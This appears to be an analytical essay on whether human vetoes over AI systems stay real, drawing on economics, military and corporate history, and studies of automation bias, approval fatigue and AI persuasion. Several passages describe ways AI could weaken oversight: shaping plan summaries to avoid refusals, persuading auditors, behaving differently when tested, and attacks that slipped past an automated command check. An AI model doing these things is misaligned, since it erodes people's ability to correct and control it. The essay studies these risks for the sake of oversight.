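A majority gained at every step, yet all three members ended up worse off than they began. Looking ahead might not have protected them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that in many settings, including the division of money, the proposer gets his favourite outcome even when voters look ahead, whatever the initial default. Requiring unanimity would have stopped this manager, because member C would have refused the first proposal.

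### The right to decide and control over the decision

So far the human has known exactly what each proposal would mean for her. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask what her right to decide is worth when she often doesn't know this. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can have full formal authority but little real authority.

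In their model, a superior and a subordinate each look into a set of possible projects. She learns what the projects are worth with probability *s*, and he does with probability *t*. Her favourite project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth less to her on average, a share α of B. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because it is better than nothing and a project picked blindly could be very bad. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, her payoff is

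with the right to decide: sB + (1 − s)tαB

If she gives him the right to decide, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and takes her suggestion when only she is:

without it: tαB + (1 − t)sB

Subtracting one from the other, with the same effort on both sides, gives the value of her formal authority:

value of the right to decide = s × t × (1 − α) × B

The right matters only when both parties are informed and disagree. In an example with invented numbers, B is 100, α is 0.6 and the subordinate is informed 90 percent of the time.

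| Chance that the superior is informed | Her payoff if she keeps the right | Her payoff if she gives it up | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77 | 59 | 18 |
| 5% | 56.3 | 54.5 | 1.8 |
| 0% | 54 | 54 | 0 |

A superior who knows nothing can overrule every recommendation but does best never to do so. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the reasons superiors end up in this position, and a fast AI that makes many proposals creates both. In their model, rubber-stamping is a rational response to ignorance, separate from any tendency of reviewers to trust machines too much.

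This result assumes that the superior never does worse by approving the subordinate's favourite project than by doing nothing, which may not hold for AI. Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that if one of the relevant projects would harm her, and the subordinate can give her evidence she can check, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. An uninformed person can therefore use a veto to demand evidence. For this to work with an AI, it would have to supply something like a proof or a test that people could rerun, since a harmful AI could just as easily assure them that its plan is safe.

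A subordinate who expects to be overruled also puts less effort into finding good projects. That may matter less with an AI, which doesn't necessarily need a personal stake in the outcome to work hard. A more serious problem is that he may not want to keep his superior informed. In the model, he gains by helping her understand the projects only if her favourite would give him more than a fraction *t* of the benefit he would get from his own, where *t* is his chance of being informed. If he is informed 90 percent of the time, her favourite must give him more than 90 percent of what his own would. So the more capable he is, the more closely his goals must match hers before he wants her to understand the choice.

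### When a veto distorts the advice

Economists have disagreed about whether someone who knows less than an expert should keep a veto or let the expert decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto typically leaves the less informed person worse off than letting the expert decide, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Mylovanov (2008), in *Veto-based delegation*, proved that a veto can give that person the best feasible outcome if they properly choose the default, which is what happens after a veto. An invented example using the standard assumptions of this literature shows how both can be right.

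A council has to decide the height of a flood wall. Only the engineer knows the right height for the town, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres. He always wants the wall 1 metre higher than that. The council's loss is the square of the error, so being 3 metres out is nine times as bad as being 1 metre out. If the council lets the engineer decide, the wall is always 1 metre too high and the loss is 1.

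If the council keeps a veto, the existing 4-metre wall is the default. When the right height is 4.5 metres, the engineer wants 5.5. If the council believed an honest proposal of 5.5, it would work out that 4.5 was right and keep the old wall, which is closer to 4.5. This gives the engineer a reason to exaggerate and the council a reason to distrust any modest increase. In the equilibrium that conveys the most information, the wall stays at 4 metres when the right height is between 3 and 5, and the engineer proposes 8 when it is between 5 and 7. The council can believe the large proposal because an engineer who wanted only slightly more than 4 metres would rather keep the old wall than build to 8. But the new wall is up to 3 metres too high, and the council's average loss rises to 1.53, which is worse than it would be without the veto.

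Suppose instead that the council arranges for a 9-metre wall to go up unless it approves something else. It rarely needs a wall that high, so it will approve any lower proposal, and the engineer has no reason to exaggerate. He proposes the right height plus 1 metre, up to a limit of 9 metres. The average loss falls to 0.87, which is the best the council can do without the engineer's knowledge.

| Arrangement | Council's average loss |
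|---|---|
| The engineer decides | 1.00 |
| Veto, with a default of 4 metres | 1.53 |
| Veto, with a default of 9 metres | 0.87 |

Dessein took the default as given, while Mylovanov let the principal choose it. The working-paper version, *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004), restates Dessein's result as a threshold. In the example, letting the engineer decide is better as long as his bias is no more than

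(10 − default)/3

If the old wall is the default, the threshold is 2 metres, so a bias of 1 metre is too small to justify a veto. If the default is 9 metres, the threshold falls to a third of a metre, and the same bias does justify one. So whether a conflict of interest is "extreme" depends on what happens after a refusal.

Mylovanov's result gives little support for using a veto often. The veto works because the council has set the default so that it will approve nearly everything and stop only proposals above 9 metres. He says the principal must give up almost all formal control over the expert's decisions. The best default also differs from the one in Romer and Rosenthal's model, where the human did best with a default close to her ideal because she already knew what she wanted and had nothing to learn from the proposer. The council needs the engineer's knowledge, and he distorts it if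 the default often tempts the council to refuse.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto beats delegation however far apart the two sides' preferences are, provided the veto makes the expert drop low-quality proposals. Mylovanov attributed the conflict with Dessein to the default, but Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, argue that it comes mainly from assumptions about how likely different situations are. They confirm Dessein's result when all situations are equally likely, as in the flood example, but show that other probabilities easily reverse it, even with his default.

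They also apply the model to medicine. A doctor who profits from treatment recommends too much of it, and a patient who knows this may refuse. The doctor misstates the diagnosis to avoid a refusal. The patient then gets excess treatment and worse information, and the worse information can do more harm. An AI that learned which descriptions of its plans people approve could do the same kind of harm without proposing anything that looked unacceptable.

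A value veto is in some ways closer to Marino's case than to the flood wall. It is usually meant to stop a few proposals that cross a line, and it may work mainly by deterring the AI from making them. The flood example also assumes that the council knows the size and direction of the engineer's bias, whereas people may not know what an AI is aiming at. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, find that when an expert wants the same things whatever the facts, a veto is among the best arrangements if the principal is more averse than the expert to the risks of leaving the status quo. An AI with a fixed goal of its own might resemble that expert more than an engineer who wants an extra metre does.

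### The right to be wrong

Civilian control of the military is probably the most important case of people with less expertise keeping authority over people with more. American presidents and members of Congress decide whether to go to war, although generals usually know far more about how to fight one. The political scientist Peter Feaver defends this by saying that civilians have a right to be wrong. Officers should give frank advice, including warnings that a policy will fail, but then carry out lawful orders, because elected leaders are entitled to decide which risks the country takes. This is a claim of value authority, under which civilians keep the final decision even though the general may be right.

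Feaver also treats civilians and officers as principals and agents. In his account, officers' obedience depends on how closely civilians watch them and whether they expect to be punished for disobeying. President Truman punished General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951 by dismissing him after he publicly pressed to widen the Korean War to China.

Overruling the experts has sometimes turned out well. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged air strikes and an invasion, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Decades later, Americans learned that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. In other cases, overruling the experts has turned out badly. In February 2003, the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's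 civilian leaders publicly rejected his estimate and sent far fewer, and many analysts blame that decision for part of the disorder that followed.

Civilians have kept their authority over the military because it rests on more than a veto. The president can dismiss commanders, Congress controls the military's budget, and the Senate confirms senior promotions. Officers learn throughout their careers that obeying elected leaders is part of the job. The army, navy and air force also compete for funds, which gives each a reason to point out weaknesses in the others' plans.

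Civilians can also make counterproposals. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, when President Obama reviewed the war in Afghanistan in 2009, the military offered him options ranging from about 10,000 more troops to 85,000, with its commander's preferred 40,000 in between. Obama complained about the lack of a real choice and eventually sent 30,000. The episode resembles Romer and Rosenthal's model, except that the president could write his own option, which put him in a stronger position than someone who could only accept or refuse.

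### Owners who cannot run the company

Shareholders own a company but rarely know enough to manage it. Mylovanov notes that in large American companies, they vote on the board's proposals for new directors, auditors, mergers and stock issues. Aghion and Tirole nonetheless use shareholders as an example of formal authority without much real authority, because executives may dominate the board that is supposed to supervise them.

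The formula for the value of the right to decide helps explain this. An investor who owns a ten-thousandth of a company gets a ten-thousandth of the benefit from investigating a merger but pays the whole cost. She will usually stay uninformed, so *s* is close to zero and her vote is worth little.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the costs of this arrangement in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A founder who owns the whole company bears the full cost of a lavish office. If he sells 90 percent of the shares and stays on as manager, each dollar spent on the office costs him only ten cents. Jensen and Meckling call the resulting losses "agency costs" and divide them into what owners spend on monitoring, such as audits; what managers spend on showing that they can be trusted; and the loss that remains despite both, such as lavish offices that auditors fail to prevent.

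Their account also suggests why the owners' authority survives. Investors expect a manager to spend some of their money on himself, so they pay the founder less for his shares. This gives him a reason to accept audits and other limits before he sells. He submits to people who know less than he does because he needs their capital. An AI that needed nothing people could supply would have no such reason. After the sale, shareholders can sell, sue, or accept a bid from a buyer who will replace the management. A large investor or a takeover bidder has enough at stake to become informed, which can make the small shareholders' formal rights valuable again.

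A veto can have serious drawbacks and still be workable. Companies with outside shareholders pay for auditors, boards and disclosure, and still suffer from bad managers, but they can raise far more money than most founders have. A company that gave its investors no protection would save those expenses but find it harder to raise capital. The investors' veto therefore offsets part of its own expense, and the managers' rivals cannot easily gain by dropping it.

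### A veto that nobody uses

A bill that has passed both Houses of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent to become law. William III refused several bills in the 1690s. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse one, the Scottish Militia Bill, in March 1708. A French fleet carrying a Stuart claimant to the throne was heading for Scotland, and her ministers feared the militia might support him. Anne acted on their advice, so even then the Crown was not overruling those who knew more.

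Refusing a bill leaves the old law in force, which is a favourable legal default for the monarch, but a refusal would also have political consequences. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown depended on Parliament for regular grants of money and for the legal basis of a standing army. Governments later came to depend on a majority in the House of Commons. A monarch who refused an important government bill could then expect the ministers to resign, with nobody able to replace them, and an election fought over the monarchy itself. In terms of the earlier example, the legal default stayed near −1 while the actual result of a refusal moved towards −8 and beyond. Before the First World War, opponents of Irish Home Rule urged George V to refuse assent to the bill. He considered refusing, but approved it in September 1914.

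The American president has a veto similar to the British monarch's, and presidents have used it more than 2,500 times. They can survive the consequences of a refusal because they have their own voters and don't need the support of Congress to stay in office. British monarchs lost that independence, and each generation without a refusal made a new one harder to defend. Expertise is not the main difference, since presidents are not generally better at drafting laws than monarchs were.

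Royal assent now gives the monarch almost no control over legislation and hardly hinders Parliament, which may be one reason it still exists. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer on the constitution, described the monarch's remaining rights as the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. If an AI system still required a person's approval but her employer could not tolerate a refusal, she would be in much the same position, though anyone who only counted her approvals would think she had a working veto.

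### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all three institutions, the people with the veto or their allies had some other source of power while the veto worked. Civilians controlled pay and promotion, and shareholders controlled capital. When the Crown lost its independent power, its veto lapsed, though nobody repealed it. These are only three cases, and the British one concerns lost political power more than lost expertise, so they can't establish how common the pattern is. But no veto among them lasted by legal right alone.

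The experts were also human. A general who wanted to seize power would need thousands of other people to obey him, many of whom would refuse. Managers want salaries and fear prison. Both grew up in the societies they serve and share many of those societies' values, which limits how far they are likely to exploit an advantage. An AI may lack these ties, and if it operates many machines directly, it may not need other people's obedience.

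In some respects, AI could be easier to control. Engineers can test the same model thousands of times in simulated emergencies and compare its answers, which no legislature can do with a general. They can also keep an earlier version as a fallback. These advantages shrink if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if its operators have come to depend on the newest version.

Civilians and shareholders could also turn to independent experts. A president could ask a retired general whether a plan made sense, and shareholders could hire an auditor. If no human expert can keep up with an AI, the second opinion may have to come from another AI. If the two disagreed, people who could not follow the argument would have to decide which one to believe.

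## Whether people who cannot do the work can judge it

People often reject work they could not do themselves. A patient who knows no surgery can turn down an operation, and voters who could not draft a budget can reject one. If judging a plan takes different abilities from making one, people could keep a useful veto over AI long after it surpassed them at the work. But they would still need to know what the plan would do, and a patient usually relies on a surgeon to explain what an operation would do.

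### Five steps to a refusal

Suppose a county uses an AI to decide where to station its ambulances, and an official has to approve each change. The AI recommends moving one ambulance from a remote valley to the city. The average response time across the county would fall from 9 minutes to 8, but in the valley it would rise from 12 to 25. The official would think this unacceptable if she considered it properly. To stop the move, she has to get through five steps.

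| Step | In the example | Does it take skill at the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a question of values arises | See that some people will wait longer so that others wait less | Often |
| Understand the consequences | Learn how much longer the valley will wait and how many more people may die | Yes, or a reliable account from someone who has the skill |
| Judge them | Decide whether a faster average justifies leaving the valley exposed | No |
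| Be able to refuse | Have the authority, the time and a tolerable alternative | Not to say no, but someone must be able to run the alternative |
| Be willing to refuse | Accept the blame for a slower average | No, though people who doubt their own understanding may hold back |

If the plan reaches her as a list of map coordinates, nothing about it looks like a decision about who has to wait. Let *n*, *u*, *j*, *a* and *w* be her chances of getting through the five steps, each counted only among the cases where she got through the earlier ones. Then

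chance that she refuses a plan she should refuse = n × u × j × a × w

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she notices half of such cases, understands the consequences in 60 percent of those, and gets through the other three steps 95, 95 and 90 percent of the time. She would then stop about 24 percent of the plans she should. Perfect judgment about values would raise this only to 26 percent, while noticing every case would raise it to 49 percent. An official with sound values and full authority can still miss about three out of four unacceptable plans because she doesn't see what they do.

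So competence and values are only partly separate, since someone who cannot foresee an outcome cannot object to it. But the official needs much less skill than the AI. She has to know only what the valley would lose, not the best place for every ambulance, and someone she had reason to trust could tell her what the loss would be. She could also refuse everything she didn't understand, but many of those refusals would be false vetoes.

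### Why reviewers stop looking

Reviewers can fail to notice a problem even when they have the skill to see it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong suggestions without checking them, or to overlook problems the system didn't flag. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots did both. They went wrong about 55 percent of the time, even though they had the information that would have revealed the error. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues from a field experiment with 181 recruiters and nearly 8,000 résumés that a more accurate AI can help its users less, because they have less reason to make an effort.

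*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem that develops more slowly. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared in the rare emergency when she has to take over. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot cut out at high altitude, and the pilots had to fly by hand using skills they had not practised for years. They put the aircraft into a stall and misread the instruments.

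Hallsworth contrasts them with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that alarms reporting an American nuclear attack were false. On this account Petrov was correcting an error, although he is sometimes held up as a model of human conscience. He knew that instruments can be wrong, which even an officer willing to launch missiles would have wanted to know.

*Approval fatigue* happens when a system asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention. The best figures come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action. Most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

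Anthropic therefore ran a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

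An automated check that Anthropic built blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it let through. Adding human reviewers who behaved as the testers did would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, which replaces most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also worked in a mock environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The test measured whether people notice destructive commands, which hardly anyone wants to run by accident, so it did not involve a conflict of values. If people miss a dangerous command in plain view, they are unlikely to do better with a plan whose harm is harder to see.

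Many users have also given up the chance to refuse commands before they run. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users may supervise differently, though. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 percent to around 9 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

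Users' reasons for interrupting the agent had little to do with values. In 32 percent of cases they were supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5 percent involved a change in what the user wanted. Claude classified the reasons, and the list covers only the common ones. These users were mostly programmers who could see that the agent had gone wrong, and they may stop stepping in once the work is beyond their ability.

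### Whether overseeing AI erodes the skill to oversee it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is already happening. They apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. The person overseeing it starts to skim and approve, gets less practice at the underlying work, and becomes less able to tell when something is wrong.

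Several steps in this argument rest on other researchers' measurements. People take fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI's answer is accurate. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users prefer models that flatter them. One early study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model.

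The conclusion is an inference. Brain activity during essay writing does not measure how well someone reviews an agent's work, and much of the evidence about overseeing agents is developers' own accounts of losing attention, which can recover. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test shows that people who had already answered many requests were less alert, not that they had lost a skill. To show lasting erosion, researchers would have to test the same reviewers before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work themselves. Bainbridge's irony and the experience of pilots make erosion likely, but how fast it happens with AI agents is unclear.

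Mitchell and colleagues add a second inference that matters more for values. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next reviewer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and have not measured it. The loop would not require an AI that wanted to deceive anyone, since the ambulance planner might simply learn that officials approve plans faster when the summary gives the average response time and leaves out the valley.

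### Tests of review for discrimination

Many governments rely on human reviewers to prevent unjust decisions by algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He found that they depend on people being able to do the job, while the evidence suggests that they cannot. He also argued that the policies let agencies and software vendors escape responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. He compared the policies with existing research and did not test any reviewers.

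The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large test, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used the applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality.

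In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from the fair version and a third had advice from the generic one. The researchers told those with advice which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted towards the AI's grade. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

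Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI advice, they favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI, which also led them to favour Germans over Italians. Yet they followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore say they found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, and not automation bias. An AI can evidently change the pattern of people's decisions even when they ignore much of its advice.

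Lack of skill can hardly explain the professionals' failure. The researchers had told them about the discrimination and shown them where it entered the grade, and they could pick either applicant. They only had to judge the discrimination unacceptable and act on that judgment. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. In the experiment, making the models fairer by removing gender and nationality also lowered their measured accuracy from about 91 percent to 84.5.

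This makes the experiment a good test of what employees do when nobody has given them the job of preventing discrimination. It is a weaker guide to what reviewers would do if they had clear instructions to refuse discriminatory decisions and no financial stake in the result. It also raises the problem of whose values a veto protects, because a reviewer who shares a system's bias is a weak safeguard against it. When asked directly, 60 percent of the professionals said they preferred German applicants.

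In an experiment at the University of Washington, the qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could choose fairly without rejecting someone better qualified. They chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices tended to follow the bias in the advice.

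Review does sometimes work. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. It also reports its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The child welfare experts were specialists who had their own reasons to doubt the advice. Reviewers will have such reasons less often as AI becomes more skilled than they are.

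### When the system argues its own case

Judging a plan's consequences takes no skill at the task, but people's judgments also depend on what others tell them, and an AI that proposes a plan usually explains it too. The AI may therefore influence the step that had seemed safest from its progress.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved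 people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under them. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and the claims' accuracy made little difference. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

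The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI than after talking to professional fundraisers. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI's effect on donations was more than three times the fundraisers' effect.

Some of this evidence may overstate the danger to a veto. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers, and none of them was reviewing an AI's plan. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could persuade the people who audit it, but they didn't test this. A trained auditor who knows that the system has an interest in her answer may be harder to persuade. But she has to decide the same day, before any effect has faded, and she may read the system's explanations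 every working day for years.

Experiments on moral judgment support the same conclusion. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett report three studies in which people trusted human advisers more than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons could make it less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found a similar result when people judged whether to sacrifice one life to save five.

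*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment with 165 people in which an AI gave answers that contradicted accepted moral norms. When it explained its answers, it swayed participants about as much as a human majority did. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their ratings moved in the intended direction and had moved further two weeks later. The participants hadn't realised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The sample was small, and the persistence is hard to reconcile with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found, so it is uncertain how long such changes last.

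People change their minds for good reasons too, and an official who approves the ambulance plan after learning that it would save 20 lives a year may still be judging independently. But if reviewers can't tell true claims from false ones, their approval after a conversation with the AI is weak evidence that the plan is acceptable to them.

### Remedies and what they depend on

Designers can strengthen particular steps of a veto, but some of the remedies help by bringing in more AI.

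| Remedy | Step it mainly helps | Does it bring back dependence on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing consequences in terms a lay person can judge | Noticing and understanding | Yes, if an AI writes the description |
| A separate AI that checks proposals | Noticing and understanding | Yes |
| Forming a view before seeing the recommendation | Judging | No |
| Breaks and rotation | Noticing | No |
| Practice without AI | Understanding | No |
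| Independence from whoever gains by approval | Willingness | No |

If the ambulance plan came with a sentence saying that people in the valley would wait 13 minutes longer, the official would need no technical skill to see the problem. Anthropic's figures give some indirect support for this approach. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out single actions. A plan is closer to how people think about what they want than a single action is. But users may also reject plans because plans are more often wrong, or because sending one back is an easy way to refine it, so the gap doesn't prove that plain descriptions make people better judges.

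Someone still has to write the sentence about the valley. If the planning AI writes it, it can leave out whatever would lead to a refusal. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions. This would catch false reports of past actions, but there is no record to check a forecast about the valley against. A county could instead set the questions in advance and require every plan to state the longest wait in each district. People would then decide what is relevant, even if they needed a machine to supply the figures.

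The evidence of effectiveness is strongest for a separate AI. Anthropic's automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, though it missed 11 percent of them, as the software developer Willison pointed out. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the check, which missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Moving an ambulance is none of these, and a check can't be expected to flag a conflict of values that it was not instructed to look for.

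People who use one AI system to check another then depend on the checker, and this helps only if the two systems don't fail on the same cases. If the same company trained both on similar data, they may miss the same errors. People can reduce this risk by using checkers from different developers and by comparing samples of the checkers' verdicts with careful human judgments.

Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it also shows how often the AI changes people's minds. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments that support the practice, and early evidence that users dislike systems that discourage overreliance. Stating general values beforehand may not be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, all the professionals said which kinds of applicant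 they favoured before they chose, and the discriminatory AI still shifted their choices. An official would have to record a view on the specific case, for instance by writing down the longest wait she would accept in the valley. This takes no skill at planning, but she could not do it for hundreds of decisions a day.

Limiting how much the AI may write to the reviewer would be another protection that needs no second AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, a length limit removed the AI's advantage over elite debaters, but the AI was still about as persuasive as they were. A short message also has less room for facts the reviewer needs.

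Breaks and rotation address fatigue, but Anthropic's test suggests they would achieve little alone, since even the testers who met the dangerous command early refused it only 17 percent of the time. They can also be hard to fit around a heavy load of checking. Hallsworth cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI a lot reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. Asking people to review fewer, more important decisions would deal with both problems.

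Practicing without the AI, as pilots do when they fly by hand, can slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. At best, it keeps reviewers as good as people can be at the task, which is enough only while people that skilled can understand the AI's proposals. Mitchell and colleagues present practice as one of many measures to use together, and don't claim any single one would be enough.

None of this helps when a reviewer sees the problem but lets it pass because her employer wants the approval. To prevent that, Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating reviewers from those who benefit from approval and removing targets that reward volume. Green would move much of the decision to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the case. People would have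 time to consider the values at stake and could consult experts from outside the agency. They would still have no say in individual decisions that nobody had foreseen.

### Real and apparent vetoes

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for systems in which people believe a human is deciding but a machine has full control. (A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, like the shutter sound on a phone camera.) Their most serious example of a misleading appearance is the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice after pilots who seemed to have the power to override the software tried to use it and could not regain control. European data protection guidance similarly requires that review be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer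 have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The World Economic Forum's article proposes asking whether the human could still do the job without the AI. This is a reasonable test for someone whose role is to correct errors, but it is too strict for someone whose role is to veto decisions based on their values. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion could never have performed the operation, but her refusal is a real veto as long as the surgeon abides by it.

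A high approval rate is also ambiguous. A reviewer who approves 97 percent of proposals may be inattentive, or the system may rarely propose anything bad, perhaps because it has learned what she refuses. A better test is to plant proposals that she ought to refuse, as Anthropic's researchers did with dangerous commands. If reviewers refused all of 30 planted cases, their employer could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten cases of that kind. For questions of value, whoever has the authority to set the limits would first have to say which proposals cross them. The planted cases would also have to look like the system's real proposals, and the reviewers would have to agree to this monitoring, which an employer could misuse.

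The test should continue after the official refuses, to check whether her refusal holds. Suppose the county slips the valley plan in among the week's genuine proposals, and she spots it and says no. She has a real veto if the ambulance stays in the valley, but not if her manager approves the plan that afternoon because the average response time is due in a report on Friday.

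## What a veto costs and how its placement changes the cost

Any veto that people use has costs, and whoever bears them has a reason to weaken it. For example, a manager who overrides a refusal in order to improve Friday's average is avoiding one of those costs.

The most obvious cost of a veto is the reviewer's time. If an official costs the county $40 an hour and spends half an hour on a plan, her review adds $20 to the plan's cost.

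Delay is a separate cost, because a plan waits while she deals with other plans as well as while she reads it. In the simplest model of a queue, where plans arrive at random and reviews vary in length,

average wait = average review time × u/(1 − u)

where *u* is the share of her working time that reviews take up. With half-hour reviews, a plan waits half an hour if she is busy half of the time, 4.5 hours if she is busy 90 percent of the time, and 9.5 hours at 95 percent. To keep delays short, an employer has to pay reviewers to be idle for part of the day.

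A false veto loses whatever good the refused plan would have done. Other good plans never reach the official. Suppose the ambulance planner finds one plan that cuts the average response time by 60 seconds, for reasons spread over thousands of small patterns in traffic and emergency calls, and another that cuts it by 40 seconds, for reasons that fit on a page. If officials usually refuse plans they can't follow, a planner trained on their approvals will propose the simpler one. The county then loses an average of 20 seconds per call, and the loss won't appear in any record of refusals. Someone could estimate it by comparing the best plan the AI can find with the best one it proposes. The county might accept the loss because people can check a plan they can follow.

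Finally, reviewers have to maintain their ability to judge. If they spend a fifth of their working time on training and on practice without AI, each $20 review costs $25. For AI research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. At least one of those people would have to understand each key aspect, though nobody would have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field knows. If they failed the audit, development of that piece would stop until they fixed the problem, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's releases.

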